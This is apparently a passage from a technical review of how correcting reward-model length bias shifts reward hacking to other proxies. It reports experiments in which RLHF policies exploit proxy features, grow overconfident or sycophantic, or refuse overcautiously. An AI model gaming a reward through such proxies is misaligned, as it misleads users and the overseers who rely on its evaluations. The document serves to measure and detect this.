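Lamparth and colleagues prove in a matching theorem that a developer can identify the outcome from the average true reward and the average of each listed proxy under both trained policies. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by these same averages. The theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure. It also covers direct preference optimisation, since it only compares the two policies, regardless of how they were trained.

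The test requires someone to measure the true reward and decide which features count as proxies, and neither can be done with preference data alone. A policy can also exploit a feature that nobody listed. For example, one of the Skywork reward models favours triple spaces between words on some topics, a feature most lists would omit. Lamparth and colleagues accept that passing the test shows only that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

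Comparing averages can also miss changes in a policy's behaviour. A policy might become overconfident on hard questions and hedge more on easy ones, leaving its average confidence the same. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but expect it to matter little for length, confidence and sycophancy, where the known biases mostly shift the average.

With finite samples, a measured change is rarely exactly zero, so they suggest ignoring changes smaller than about two standard errors. If a developer tracks three independent proxies and none has really changed, at least one will exceed this threshold about 14% of the time. They accept these false alarms to miss fewer real substitutions.

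### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in ordinary RLHF. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting, for 600 steps each.

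They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. On TriviaQA, the policy also output a probability that its answer was right.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
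| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Sycophancy (last row) showed no clear trend.

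With the 8-point penalty, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widens from 0.24 to 0.43. About four-fifths of the increase comes from lower accuracy and one-fifth from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, which reward models are known to favour, but they did not directly test whether the policy gained reward by sounding confident. Based on the formula above, another possible explanation is that this model's shorter responses were more confident to begin with. Lamparth and colleagues also did not count refusals. More refusals would lower TriviaQA accuracy, though they consider an increase in refusals unlikely.

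The penalty was also heavy for a reward model with little length bias to correct. Without it, responses grew by only 12 tokens, although a cap of 256 tokens during training may have limited the growth. The 4-point penalty brought length back to roughly where it started, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from noise. The harm was clear at 8 points, where responses ended up well below their original length.

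The researchers used one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. They also fixed the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. However, they cite a supporting result from Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three larger models with a different reward model. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem appeared to be overcautious refusals.

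Controlling length need not lower chat quality. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) introduces a method that rescales rewards instead of subtracting a fixed amount per token. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, length stayed at 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. These numbers don't show whether confidence or factual accuracy changed, so the result could be a success or a contaminated success.

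### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the calibration by Huang and colleagues and the removal of a verbosity direction by Fein and colleagues, both described earlier. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and selected the one that each of five reward models scored highest, with and without each correction. The next table shows the correlation between score and length among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and how often a judge preferred the response selected with the correction to the one selected without it, after adjusting for length.

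| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, direction removed | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
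| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Calibration reduces the average correlation between score and length when all prompts are pooled, from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value, but not among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-N chooses between. There the average rises slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three reward models switch from scoring longer responses higher to scoring shorter ones higher. Two of the five make significantly worse picks than before.

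On the school mathematics questions in GSM8K, calibration has the opposite effect. After it, all five reward models favour longer responses to the same question, and the share of correct responses among those AllenAI-Llama-8B selects falls from 71.5% to 67.9%. This is probably because harder questions have longer answers with lower scores. A curve fitted to all the questions together would then show scores falling with length, and the correction would raise the scores of longer responses.

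Removing the direction did better on most reward models but did the most damage to one, AllenAI-Llama-8B. The comparison somewhat favours removal. The direction comes from long and short answers to the same question, which suits a test within prompts, and Fein and Lamparth helped develop the method. Lamparth and colleagues ran calibration at a default strength, without tuning it for each reward model, as Huang and colleagues had done.

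The changes in win rate are small, and the adjustment for length is imperfect. Yuan and colleagues (2025) moved one model's length-adjusted win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking it for responses of different lengths. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses, so the losses could come from selecting for those features instead of length, or from overcorrecting for length.

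### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing reward-model biases and found none that reported enough to establish success as they define it. The true reward fell in at least one setting in five of the papers, although the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-N tests above. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track a full list of other proxies. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward. These include the reweighting study by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who trained no policy. None of the 30 measured a trained policy's confidence.

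This doesn't mean that the corrections failed. The survey applies a standard that its authors had just proposed, and a developer may be happy with a contaminated success. In the twelve papers with better policies, it is still unclear whether the improvement came with a new bias or with a loss elsewhere that the chosen measure missed, as MMLU did in the training experiment.

The failures fit the earlier calculations on balancing data by length. Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced their preference pairs so that length no longer predicted the label, then trained a policy on the balanced data. Its responses averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training, and it won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. This would be expected if balancing had turned a reward for length into a penalty.

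The paper appears to have no published replies or independent replications of its experiments yet. Fein and colleagues mention its argument as a plausible reason why some biases resist correction, but their paper shares three authors with it.

### How well benchmarks predict policies

An audit score can help predict the result of optimisation but can't guarantee it. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimised policies against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N selection worked and 0.61 with the results of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise concludes that benchmark accuracy is a good guide for best-of-N, but is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning.

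How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of policies trained against it depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports training the same starting model against 17 different reward models. Accuracy on the M-RewardBench benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on the CARE benchmark explained more than 60%. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlations with policy results range from 0.03 to 0.37 across three benchmarks. These values appear to come from ranking only six reward models, which is too few to distinguish any of the correlations from zero.

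*R-Align* (2026) reports training two Qwen3-8B policies, each with a different reward model, where the two reward models had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks while the other collapsed.

An improvement can also fail to show up on a benchmark. Shen and colleagues (2023), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, fine-tuned a reward model to make its judgements more consistent. Its accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, but people found the resulting policy more useful (57.8% versus 50.9%).

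Most of these studies compare different reward models, but a developer testing a correction compares two versions of the same model, and their benchmark scores may be even closer.

### A test protocol

The steps below adapt the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues for a developer who has corrected a reward model for length. The developer runs each step with both the original and the corrected scores.

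1. **Set length against quality on held-out pairs.** Take questions with checkable answers and write a short and a long version of a correct answer and of a wrong one. Accuracy should be about the same whether the correct answer is the longer or the shorter of the two. If the gap between these accuracies changes sign after the correction, the correction has overshot.
2. **Compare the spread of the scores.** Calculate their standard deviation within prompts before and after the correction, and rescale the corrected scores to match. Otherwise the two policies effectively train with different values of $\beta$.
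3. **Run best-of-N from at least two starting models.** Choose models from different families, because the outcome depends on how length correlates with other features in each model's responses. The developer can sample the responses once and reuse them for every version of the reward model.
4. **Train briefly if the reward model will be used for training.** Best-of-64 selection moves the responses by a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, and reinforcement learning can go much further.
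5. **Track the other proxies and correctness.** The next table lists what to measure. The measure of correctness should not come from the reward model or from a judge with the same instructions.
6. **Try weaker corrections.** If the full correction makes the policy worse, apply a quarter, half and three-quarters of it. If one of these beats the uncorrected version, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length was probably carrying real information about quality.

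| What to track | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens per response to the same prompts | Falls well below the starting model's length |
| Confidence | Stated probability of being right, next to actual accuracy | Rises while accuracy stays the same or falls |
| Sycophancy | Share of correct answers abandoned when the user objects | Rises |
| Correctness | Checked answers, both free-form and multiple-choice | Falls in either format |
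| Refusals | Share of harmless requests the policy declines | Rises |

Adding training runs reduces uncertainty more than adding test questions. In the training experiment, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy with the 8-point penalty is 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone would give an interval of only about three percentage points either side, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the four runs. Comparing one run with the correction to one without it could easily have missed or exaggerated the drop.

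With a sparse estimator that has named features, a developer can forecast the effects of a correction before any training, using little computation. The developer samples responses from the starting model, calculates how length correlates with each other feature within prompts, and enters these correlations into the theorem's formula. For example, if length has a weight of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.3 with confidence, and $\beta$ is 0.5, removing length should raise average confidence by about 0.3 standard deviations. The forecast assumes a linear reward and normally distributed features, so it becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. The developer can still use it to decide which features to watch most closely and to judge whether two starting models are likely to respond in opposite ways.
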